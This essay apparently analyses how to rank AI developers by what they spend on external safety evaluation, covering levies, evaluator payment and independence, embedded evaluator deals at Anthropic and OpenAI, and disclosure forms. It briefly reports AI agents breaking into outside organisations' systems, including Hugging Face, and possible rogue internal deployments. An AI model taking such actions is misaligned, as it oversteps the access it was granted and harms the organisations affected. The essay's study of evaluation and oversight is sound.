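Nuclear companies bear even more of the cost. A 2019 law requires the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover roughly its whole budget from fees, apart from certain excluded activities. Fees have recently covered around 85% of the total budget. The commission bills companies by the hour for reviewing their applications and spreads most of the remaining costs over its licence holders through annual fees.

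AI developers already face small levies of this kind. The RAISE Act charges large developers a pro rata share of the cost of administering the law, and the amendment to SB 315 contains a similar fee. MultiState notes that California's law has no such fee. The two measures with fees don't require the state to test models, so a ranking should not count the payments as spending on external evaluation.

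A levy that did pay for government tests could change a ranking, and how the cost was divided would matter as much as the amount. Suppose the government's half of Developer B's tests cost $1 million, and only Developers A and B pay the levy. A still spends $2 million on its own outside tests.

| How the levy works | A's total | B's total | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levy | $2.00m | $0 | $2.00m |
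| B pays the full cost of its tests | $2.00m | $1.00m | $1.00m |
| B pays 85% | $2.00m | $0.85m | $1.15m |
| B pays two-thirds | $2.00m | $0.67m | $1.33m |
| A and B split the full cost equally | $2.50m | $0.50m | $2.00m |
| A and B split it by revenue, and A's is three times B's | $2.75m | $0.25m | $2.50m |

If the government bills by the hour, as the nuclear regulator does for applications, B pays for its own tests and A's lead shrinks. If the two companies share the cost equally, A's lead is the same as with no levy, because A pays for half the tests on B's model. If they pay in proportion to revenue, the levy makes A look even more generous, although A has paid only what it is legally required to pay.

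Levy payments also aren't evidence of how much a developer cares about safety, since it has no choice about paying. A ranking should list them on their own line, next to the evaluations they paid for. None of these levies would affect the charity's half of B's tests, which B would still get for free.

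## Should a developer get more credit for paying its evaluators?

A ranking by spending puts Developer A $2 million ahead of Developer B, while a ranking by evaluators' independence would probably put B first. Both rankings could give developers bad incentives. If spending earns credit, a developer has a reason to avoid METR, which refuses fees, and hire a firm that charges. Rewarding independence instead gives developers a reason to get all their tests free from charities and governments, even if they could easily afford to pay.

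Evaluators disagree about payment too. METR says its independent funding helps keep its research accurate. Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, because it wants evaluation to become an established industry (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025).

### Why payment might bias an evaluation

The argument that payment biases findings has four premises:

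1. The developer chooses the evaluator and pays it.
2. The evaluator wants the developer to hire it again.
3. The evaluator expects harsh findings to make that less likely.
4. The evaluator can soften its findings without anyone noticing.

If all four are true, a paid evaluator will probably report fewer problems than it would if it had nothing to lose. It could do this without lying, for example by stopping its search for jailbreaks a few days early or giving the model the benefit of the doubt when a transcript is ambiguous.

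Developer A chose and paid its evaluators, who probably want repeat business, as most companies do. We know less about how developers react to bad news, but an evaluator that fears a bad reaction has a reason to soften its findings, whether or not the fear is justified. Evaluators have less room to soften the results of an automated benchmark than a judgement about whether a model was trying to deceive its users.

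### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from outside AI. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution and report the readings to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 of these factories. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a new auditing system and left the rest under the old one.

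Under the new system, each factory got a randomly assigned auditor. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the readings, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in the air), but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories responded by reducing their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much pollution varies from one factory to another), and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts.

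Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they were more honest under the new one. So the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The trial is strong evidence that the four premises can all hold in a real market. But the researchers changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much they paid, and whether anyone checked the audits, all at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the change of payer. Auditors in both groups earned fees, so the trial doesn't show that unpaid evaluators are more honest than paid ones. If anything, it suggests that evaluators should get a decent fee from someone other than the company they examine.

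The bias could be smaller in AI evaluations than in pollution audits. The factories had to stay under a legal limit, but most AI evaluations have no pass mark, so there is less reason to fake a particular number. The bias could also be larger, because it is much harder to show that an evaluator should have worried more about a strange transcript than it is to measure a chimney again.

### Who pays for credit ratings?

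Credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, provide more direct evidence about paying evaluators. They used to charge investors for ratings, but in the early 1970s they began charging the companies that issue the bonds. Moody's switched several years before Standard & Poor's (S&P), which switched in 1974.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of 797 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave the same bonds higher ratings on average than S&P did. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was in bonds where S&P had the most to gain from pleasing the issuer, such as those likely to bring in large fees.

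This wasn't a randomised experiment, and we can't tell from it which ratings were more accurate, since S&P might have been too strict before 1974. But it compares the same agencies rating the same bonds with different payers, so it isolates the effect of payment better than the Gujarat trial does.

The 2008 financial crisis is weaker evidence that issuer payment biases ratings, though people cite it more often. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities given Moody's top rating in 2006 later lost it. But the agencies also used poor models and, like most people at the time, failed to foresee how far house prices would fall.

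### What would protect a paid evaluator?

Apollo Research refuses any work where its pay depends on the outcome, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both say they don't tie payment to results. This rule prevents outright bribery, but evaluators can still hope that a favorable result will bring repeat business. Rating agencies have the same incentive, even though they don't charge more for a better grade.

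It probably helps an evaluator to have several clients. One that earns $10 million a year could survive losing a client that pays $1 million, but might have to lay off half its staff if it lost one that pays $6 million. But only a handful of companies train frontier models. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a proposal to stop evaluators who work inside one lab from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but could make an evaluator more dependent on one developer. Having many clients also doesn't seem to have solved the problem for Moody's and S&P.

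A pooled fund is a better answer because no single developer can cut off the evaluator's income. Five developers could each pay $1 million a year into a fund that hires evaluators for all of them. An outside body should control the money, because if the developers ran the fund themselves, an evaluator that embarrassed several of them could lose all its work at once.

That body could also assign the evaluators, as the researchers did in Gujarat. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate certain complex securities, but the final law required a study first and regulators never adopted the idea. Assignment would be harder in AI because so few organisations can do the most specialised tests, and choosing randomly between two evaluators would offer little protection. The body would also need the power to make developers give the chosen evaluator access.

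Repeat checks would be easier to introduce. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests, which might add $100,000 to a $500,000 evaluation. For an unreleased model, however, the developer would have to give the second team access too.

None of these measures deals with the evaluators' personal finances. A researcher who owns $1 million of shares in a developer may care more about its reputation than about their employer's fee. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer. Outside its evaluation contracts, it also refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates. The published rule doesn't mention sales of other products, such as Apollo's monitoring software, which developers might also buy. METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflicts it can't remove. In an older statement, it was open to donations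 from some lab employees, but it now refuses them.

### Refusing money leaves the evaluator dependent on access

The argument works almost as well if we replace "pays it" with "gives it access" in the first premise and "hire it again" with "give it access again" in the second. An evaluator that can't get access to unreleased models can't do much of its job, however much money its donors give it.

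METR has relied largely on developers' permission to do its evaluations. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of them between March 2023 and September 2026, and 12 were partnerships with developers. The other three had no company involvement and covered models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

OpenAI had considerable power over METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol without paying for it. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post (METR, 2026). A commercial evaluator paid by OpenAI would have been more independent in that respect if its contract had guaranteed its right to publish.

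METR negotiated better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report*, which the four participating developers couldn't veto. But METR acknowledged that its need for strong working relationships with companies affected how it designed the project and some of its judgements. It set a fairly high bar for challenging the companies' redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment.

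The omitted claims don't seem very worrying, since a careful author would leave out a weak and irrelevant criticism of anybody. The high bar for challenging redactions is more serious because it could have kept useful evidence from readers. METR stands by its conclusions, which weren't especially favourable to the companies. It judged that AI agents inside them could plausibly have started small rogue deployments. METR also deserves credit for telling readers about these pressures. Other evaluators may face the same ones and say nothing, so a ranking shouldn't mark METR down for disclosing them.

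### Evaluators who work inside the developer

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer for long periods, can see far more than someone who tests a finished model, but they depend heavily on the developer for access.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The outside researchers who investigated had a total of six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. In September, Anthropic pledged to accept embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access".

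Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, while nonprofits in its other pilots would use their own funds. Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group, which seems to be the kind of arrangement a group of evaluators opposed in an open letter. They argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the labs they assess.

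METR has sent six people into Anthropic too, with employee-level access, as Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* reported in October. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security executive quoted in the article, welcomed this but argued that six people can't audit a whole frontier lab. He is probably right, though six people with wide access could still find a lot.

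OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside models. The terms differ a lot, as the table shows for five of the arrangements.

| Evaluator and developer | Who pays the evaluator? | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic had yet to settle the details in October |
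| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Employee-level access for six people |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Presumably OpenAI, as Apollo normally charges | Six people for four months; OpenAI pre-approves the staff they can speak to |
| METR at OpenAI | METR's donors | Initially one large training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |

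Apollo Research had published its own principles for embedded evaluations on 30 September, which it summarises as a framework for publicly reported assessments of specific claims. Its agreement with OpenAI follows that pattern. Apollo Research will assess four claims, including that OpenAI's training didn't reward models for working against their developers, and publish two reports.

Transluce isn't taking a fee, but OpenAI still has a good deal of control over its work. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff, decides on their requests for further access, and can request redactions. Transluce controls the rest of its report and will publish which requests OpenAI declined. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted version.

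Apollo Research has some comparable protections, although OpenAI is probably paying it. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

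Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The prospect of a sale that large could influence an evaluator's owners far more than any plausible fee, and a rule about payment for evaluations would not cover that prospect.

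Critics focused on access more than money. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. That is fair for a pilot, but the access is still well short of what Altman promised.

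As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI also both wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators publish, according to people familiar with the talks cited by Reuters. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions and that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was seeking only the redaction of confidential information, not approval over full reports.

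### One scale or two?

Someone who wants a single ranking could discount spending on evaluators that aren't fully independent, but this would still give no credit for free evaluations. If we counted A's $2 million at half its value, A would get credit for $1 million. B paid no fees, so it would get no credit, however independent its evaluators were.

Adding the points for spending and independence doesn't work much better. Suppose one developer gets 10 for spending and 4 for independence, and another gets 4 and 10. Both total 14, although the first bought a lot of testing from evaluators it controlled, and the second paid little but gave independent evaluators access. Readers would want to know about this difference, and the total doesn't show it.

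METR's work at Anthropic and OpenAI shows why payment can't be used to measure independence either. METR takes no fee from either company, so a score based on payment would treat the two arrangements as equally independent. But METR has employee-level access at Anthropic and a much narrower assignment at OpenAI. Anthropic also pays Accenture, a business partner, but not METR, so a single score for Anthropic would hide the difference between its arrangements.

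We need two scales, one for what the developer spent and another for how freely the evaluator could work. The second should cover who paid the evaluator, who chose it, what it could see, whether the developer could block publication, and what other business the two have together. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposed template for reporting AI evaluations, is a good model because it already separates the auditor's identity, its access to resources and the integrity of the process.

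On these scales, a developer that pays its evaluators should get credit for the fee as spending, but no extra credit for independence. It also shouldn't automatically lose much for paying. A developer that pays into a pool and lets an outside body choose the evaluator should score higher on independence than one that gets a free evaluation but can veto the report.

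## How does the crediting rule change the ranking?

Even if we measure independence separately and rank developers only on money, we still have to decide whose money counts. A crediting rule sets how much of an evaluation counts towards a developer's total, so changing the rule can change which developer ranks first.

This example uses three new hypothetical developers. A spends $40 million a year on in-house evaluation and uses no outside evaluators. B spends $25 million in-house and pays contractors $10 million. C spends $20 million in-house and gives outside evaluators free tokens, which would sell for $5 million at list price but cost C $1 million to provide. Those evaluators spend $18 million of donated and public money evaluating C's models. For simplicity, we ignore the tokens that B's contractors use.

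| What counts | A | B | C | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house work only | $40m | $25m | $20m | A |
| Everything the developer funds, tokens at list price | $40m | $35m | $25m | A |
| Everything the developer funds, tokens at marginal cost | $40m | $35m | $21m | A |
| All work on its models, tokens at list price | $40m | $35m | $43m | C |
| All work on its models, tokens at marginal cost | $40m | $35m | $39m | A |
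| External work paid for in cash | $0 | $10m | $0 | B |

Each developer comes first under some rule. When we count all the work on a developer's models, whether A or C leads depends only on how we value the tokens. C has $38 million before tokens, so it passes A only if the tokens are worth more than $2 million, or 40% of their list price. If C's list prices were low enough to put it just behind A, it could take first place by raising them, even if no one ran another test.

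### In-house work only

This rule measures how much evaluation a developer pays its own staff to do. A government might want the figure if it worried that a developer would have to assess a dangerous model without time to bring in outside evaluators. Developers with large teams and few outside partners, like A, would also favour this rule.

B could game the rule by putting its contractors on the payroll, which would raise its total from $25 million to $35 million with no extra testing. A developer could also buy an evaluator. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, for example, Goodfire's work on OpenAI's models would have become in-house work. Relabeling ordinary product testing as safety evaluation would be even easier.

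The main problem is that A ranks first although nobody outside the company checks its work. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) complain in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that AI companies "grade their own homework", and A is the extreme case. Dollars are also a poor measure of effort when salaries differ. If A pays each evaluator $800,000 a year and C pays $400,000, then both employ 50 people, but A gets twice the credit.

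### Everything the developer funds

To measure how much of its own resources a developer puts into evaluation, we should count its in-house work, the fees it pays outsiders and its gifts. This measure comes closest to what people usually mean when they ask who invests more. Rich developers would favour it, and so would donors who want to know how much of the burden the companies carry.

A developer could game the crediting rule by valuing its tokens at list price or by announcing large sums that it will spend later. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this kind of evaluation. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, five times A's whole budget. But this investment is only expected, and some of the money may train people who later test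 other companies' models. A ranking should exclude Accenture's share from Anthropic's total and credit Anthropic's share only when it is spent. It should also list what Anthropic spends on evaluating its own models separately from the rest.

Under this rule, C ranks last, even at list price, although outsiders examine its models far more than A's. This ranking is reasonable as a measure of what developers sacrifice, but it would mislead a customer trying to choose the best-tested model.

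### All work on its models, whoever pays

That customer would prefer to count everything anyone spends on testing a developer's models. Governments might also prefer this, since they care more about whether someone has looked for a danger than about who paid. C would support it too, as would any developer whose models interest evaluators.

The rule lets a developer replace its own safety spending with other people's. At list price, C could cut its in-house budget by $2 million and still rank first, with $41 million. It could also lobby for more government testing and take credit for every dollar taxpayers spent on it.

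A worse fault is that the rule rewards accidents, because accidents attract evaluators. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Tom's Guide reported in October that METR was also investigating Anthropic's incidents, in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems. Under this rule, these break-ins would move both companies up the ranking.

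Much of the money may also have gone toward models that have since changed. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use the evaluators examined, and that they should look again after an update. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), companies often update their systems without giving outsiders the access needed to re-evaluate them. If $10 million of C's $18 million went toward a model that C has since replaced, C's total for its current models would be $33 million at list price, behind both A and B.

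### External work paid for in cash

Counting only fees shows how much evaluation a developer buys on the open market. Commercial evaluators would favour this rule, as would anyone who thinks the field needs paying customers to grow.

B could game the crediting rule by paying its contractors $5 million more and charging them $5 million for tokens they used to get free. Its score would rise from $10 million to $15 million, although B would get the extra money back. It could also dismiss some of its own evaluators and rehire them through a contractor.

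Anthropic's current arrangements show how badly the rule can fail. The rule would count Accenture's work but not METR's free work, even though METR has the deepest access of any of Anthropic's evaluators. Anthropic has also said that pooled or government funding would be better than paying its evaluator directly (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*), yet its score would fall if governments took over the cost.

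### Credit for access

A login to a developer's internal systems costs little to provide, but it can determine what an evaluator is able to find. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports this with the Hugging Face incident, which arose long before the final version of a model existed, so no test of that version could have caught it. Most outside evaluations have not included access to developers' live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

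We could therefore credit developers for the access they grant. Evaluators would favour this, especially nonprofits that need access more than fees. A would rank last because it grants none, and the order of B and C would depend on what their evaluators could see.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes a scale that Anthropic is developing and that we could borrow. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge in public. Those in the third tier have similar publication rights and the kind of access an employee has. METR is in the third tier, and SecureBio is in the first.

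Suppose we give one point for each tier. Anthropic gets 4 points if we add METR's and SecureBio's tiers, 2 if we average them, and 3 if we take the higher. Adding them would let a developer match METR's arrangement with three narrow projects. Averaging would be worse, because Anthropic could raise its score by dropping SecureBio. Taking the highest tier seems best, but a developer could then earn the maximum score by giving one evaluator access to one small part of the company.

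The bigger risk is that developers will grade themselves generously. OpenAI's four pilots fall short of the employee-like access that Altman promised, although ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors can get source code, training data and monitoring systems where their work requires it. But thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's first project there is narrower than the one METR had proposed.

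Counting time would not solve this, because evaluators might find more in a shorter visit with fewer restrictions. Apollo Research's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, or about 100 person-weeks, which is a lot for outside testing, but *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the arrangement as having "scoped rules of access".

A standard that developers didn't write would be safer. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have the same access to systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. The main exception is sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. METR's access at Anthropic comes close to this standard, but it excludes the model's architecture, so it would fall short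 if Anthropic's own risk assessors can see the architecture.

More access isn't always better. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that it makes evaluations more rigorous but could also strain a developer's staff and, in unlikely cases, lead to leaks. An evaluator checking whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice doesn't need the source code. We should judge whether the access was enough for the job instead of scoring it on a scale.

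### Credit for acting on findings

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even deep access may achieve little if findings "carry little weight in actual decisions". A rule that credited developers for acting on findings would come closer to measuring safety than the other rules would, and the public has more reason than anyone else to favour it.

Suppose outsiders report 10 serious faults to B and 40 to C. B repairs 9 of them and C repairs 24. B leads by the share repaired (90% against 60%), while C leads by the number repaired. Neither measure is fair. C's evaluators may have found more faults because C let them look harder, and ranking by share would then punish C for being open. Ranking by number would reward a developer for releasing a model with many faults to repair. A has no score, since no outsider has reported anything to it.

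Developers could game both versions by arguing over which faults are serious, or by blocking the exact prompt an evaluator used without fixing the underlying weakness. A second test by the same evaluator would catch some of this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on how developers should disclose or act on the results of external assessments, so there is also no agreed standard to apply. The right response may be to delay a release or to explain why the evaluator was wrong, depending on the case.

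Timing matters too. The full results of OpenAI's external tests of GPT-5.5 came too late to influence the decision to start using the model internally, though they may have influenced its public release. A simple count of repairs wouldn't distinguish between these two decisions.

For now, it seems better to record how the developer responded to each serious finding than to turn the responses into a score.

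### An evaluator that gets no help

Suppose an evaluator tests A's public model without A's help, as METR did with models from DeepSeek and Qwen. The evaluator spends $4 million, including $1 million on tokens bought from A at the normal price. If we count all work on a developer's models, A's total rises to $44 million and A overtakes C, even though A only sold the evaluator tokens. The other three money rules correctly leave A's total unchanged.

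The test may still be very useful to the public, because A had no say in how the evaluator ran it or what the evaluator published. A ranking should record the test, with a note that A didn't help.

A could deserve a little credit for access if it had promised not to obstruct such work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models without permission risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats. Some experts have called for a "safe harbour" to protect them. Such a promise costs a developer very little, so a ranking based on money would not reflect it.

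### A government test with secret results

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators prefer not to publish their full findings, and gave some of the testing by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute as examples. Evaluators can have good reasons for this, since a detailed report on how a model helps with a weapon could itself help someone build one.

Suppose $6 million of the $18 million that outsiders spend on C pays for secret government tests, and a ranking leaves those tests out. If we otherwise count all work on a developer's models, C falls from $43 million to $37 million at list price and loses first place to A. At marginal cost, C falls from $39 million to $33 million and from second place to last.

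C could fairly complain, because the government kept the results secret and C could do nothing about it. But if we took C's word for the tests, other developers could claim secret tests that were small or never happened. The government could solve most of this by confirming that the test took place and roughly how large it was. We could then count it as work on C's models, but we shouldn't treat a secret result as a pass or credit C for acting on findings that nobody else can see.

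### A small developer that nobody has time for

Developer D spends $3 million on in-house evaluation. It offers outsiders free access, but none has time to use it. This could easily happen, given that METR was too short-staffed to test even GPT-5.5. We credit D with $3 million if we count all work on its models and nothing if we count only cash fees, so it looks much like a small developer that turns evaluators away.

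A ranking should distinguish D from that developer by recording the offer, without giving it a dollar value. It should also record the terms, because a developer could offer two days of access, wait for everyone to decline, and claim that no evaluator was available. This is plausible, since Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers demanding extremely short turnaround times.

D may also need less outside testing than the others. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluation should be proportionate to the risk a system poses in use, and that a developer's own tests are sometimes enough. If D's model is much weaker than C's and only sorts invoices, we shouldn't want a charity to spend $18 million testing it.

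### Dividing by research spending

One way to help small developers is to divide each developer's total by its overall research spending. Suppose this spending is $8 billion for A, $2.5 billion for B, $1 billion for C and $30 million for D. The table gives the results with tokens valued at marginal cost.

| Share of research spending | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house work only | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 10% |
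| Everything the developer funds | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.1% | 10% |
| All work on its models | 0.5% | 1.4% | 3.9% | 10% |
| External work paid for in cash | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |

Under the first two rules, A drops from first place to last and D rises from last to first. The share is a good measure of priorities because it shows how much a developer spends on evaluation compared with everything else it could have researched. A is far richer than D but has chosen to spend a much smaller part of its money on evaluation.

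The share of a research budget spent on safety is a poor measure of scrutiny. Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon takes a certain number of experts, however little the model cost to train. D's $3 million is a tenth of its research budget, but it might not pay for one thorough round of tests across all the major risks.

The share is also easy to game. If A relabelled half of its research as product engineering, its share would double to 1% with no change in what anyone did.

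The figures for all work on a developer's models can also include money the developer didn't spend. C's 3.9% includes $18 million that was never part of C's budget, so it isn't really a share of C's spending. If outsiders spent $40 million testing D's model, D's "share" would be 143%. A developer's share should include only money it spent itself.

### Separate lines for separate questions

The most defensible approach is to list four categories of evaluation separately for each developer. In-house evaluation is the work of its own staff. Funded evaluation is what it pays outsiders, minus anything they pay back for tokens. Hosted evaluation is the non-cash support it gives outsiders, recorded as tokens at marginal cost, staff time and a description of their access. Received evaluation is what others spend on testing its models.

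| Line | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | $40m | $25m | $20m |
| Funded | $0 | $10m | $0 |
| Hosted | None | Left out of this example | $1m in tokens, plus access |
| Received | $0 | $0 | $18m |

The first three lines are all costs to the developer, so their dollar amounts can be added. The totals, which exclude the fourth line, are $40 million for A, $35 million for B and $21 million for C.

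This makes several of the tricks pointless. If B puts its contractors on the payroll, $10 million moves from one line to another and its total stays at $35 million. C gains nothing by raising its list prices. The hard cases can also be classified. The uninvited test of A's model and the secret government tests of C's model go under received evaluation, each with a note. D's offer goes under hosted evaluation, with no dollar amount.

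The best objection to keeping the lines separate is that readers want one number. Four lines for each of nine developers make 36 entries, and few customers or legislators will study them all. If the people who compile the ranking don't combine the lines, a journalist will, perhaps by adding C's $18 million to money C actually spent. It would arguably be better for experts to choose and publish the weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) does this for written policies. It gives third-party replication of a developer's evaluations a weight of 15%. OpenAI's framework scored 25% on that criterion, so it earned 3.75 of a possible 15 points. A reader who thinks the weight is too low can change it and recalculate the total.

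A single number for A, B and C would need a weight for each dollar of evaluation received from outsiders, and the ranking depends heavily on that weight. If tokens are valued at list price, C passes B once we count outsiders' money at more than 56 cents on the dollar, and passes A at more than 83 cents. If tokens are valued at marginal cost, C needs more than 78 cents to pass B and can't pass A even if we count every dollar in full. Publishing the weight is better than hiding it, but it's hard to see what evidence could show whether the right weight is 50 cents or 90.

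If a ranking must use one number, it should be the developer's own spending (the sum of the first three lines), labeled as such. A would then rank first even though no outsider has tested its models, and some readers would conclude that A is the safest. The received line and the description of access should therefore appear right next to the number, so that readers can see that A has nothing in either.

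## What would have to be disclosed for a fair comparison?

Nobody could fill in those four lines for a real developer today, because developers and evaluators don't publish most of the figures. Each developer would have to disclose its in-house spending as one annual total. A short form, completed for every external evaluation, could provide the rest.

Each of the form's twelve entries deals with something that makes current comparisons unreliable. If readers can see the model version, for instance, they won't mistake METR's review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6 for a review of Opus 4.7. The entry for other developers would show that four companies shared one *Frontier Risk Report*.

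| Entry | Who should complete it | What is public now |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Developer | Names, in most system cards and in answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey |
| Model version | Evaluator | System cards and evaluators' reports, in varying detail |
| Scope | Evaluator | The same sources; legally required transparency reports may give only an outline |
| Total cost | Evaluator | Nothing |
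| Sources of funds | Evaluator | General statements by some evaluators, without amounts for each evaluation |
| Cash paid by the developer | Developer and evaluator | Some survey answers on whether the developer pays, but no sums |
| Credits and how the developer valued them | Evaluator counts the tokens, developer values them | Token use in some evaluators' reports, but no value |
| Developer staff time | Developer | Nothing |
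| Length and depth of access | Evaluator | Some survey answers and evaluators' reports |
| Publication rights | Evaluator | Some survey answers and evaluators' own pages |
| Other developers covered | Evaluator | Names of participants, in joint reports |
| Changes made in response | Developer and evaluator | Scattered accounts in system cards and reviews |

Readers can already find at least partial answers for the seven entries that describe the evaluation, but almost none for the five on money and other resources, from total cost to staff time.

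### Describing the evaluation

The California and New York laws require developers to state in their transparency reports how far third-party evaluators took part, but a developer could do that in one sentence. Illinois will also require large developers to publish summaries of their compliance audits from 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Such a summary could confirm that a promised test took place without giving its cost.

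The version entry should identify what the evaluators tested. Besides the model's name, it should give the reasoning setting, tools, safeguards and harness (the software that lets the model carry out a task in many steps), as OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends. It should also explain which later changes to the model would make the findings out of date. None of the 20 evaluation reports examined in *Audit Cards* explained this.

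The scope entry should state the purpose of the work as well as the risks it covered. It could use the Frontier Model Forum's labels, which are confirmation, robustness (for tests using the evaluator's own methods) and supplementation. If each form had one of these labels, a ranking could count supplementation as spending but exclude it from any measure of outside scrutiny.

SecureBio sets a good example on access. It asks for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, reports which versions it got and for how long, and tells readers if that access wasn't enough. The entry should also list any requests the developer refused. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that it may be hard to anticipate every form of access an evaluator will need, so the refusals could be more informative than the original agreement.

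SecureBio also has a clear rule on publication. Developers can identify confidential business information for it to redact, but they can't use redactions to hide unfavourable findings. SecureBio also tells readers whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. One or two sentences like these would be enough for the form.

Sources can name the same developer differently. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the *Frontier Risk Report*, lists Google DeepMind as a participant, while METR lists Google. The form should identify the company that signed the agreement and the part of the company that the evaluators examined.

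Developers and evaluators are most likely to disagree about what the developer changed in response to the findings, so both should fill in that entry. For each serious finding, the developer would say whether it repaired the fault, delayed a release or rejected the finding, and the evaluator could add a short reply. If a finding is too dangerous to describe, they could record only that it exists and whether both consider it resolved.

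### Money in existing proposals

*Audit Cards* covers payment better than the other published proposals. Its template, which draws on a survey of 25 earlier works, includes how the developer chose the auditors, who funded them, what their incentives were, and how much time, computing power and funding they had.

Few evaluators were reporting such things when the paper appeared. *Audit Cards* scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 on nine features, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive information). Integrity, which covers selection and payment, averaged 0.15, the lowest of the nine. Only three reports, all from developers (two from Google and one from Cohere), scored above zero on integrity. Even these mostly described contracts with people who provided a human baseline for the tests, not with the main evaluation team.

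The sample's seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and government institutes all scored zero for integrity. These scores overstate the problem, because an evaluator may explain its funding elsewhere. METR, for example, has a general statement on its website about its no-fee policy. But a reader who has only the report can't tell whether such a statement applies to it, and the statement can change after the report comes out.

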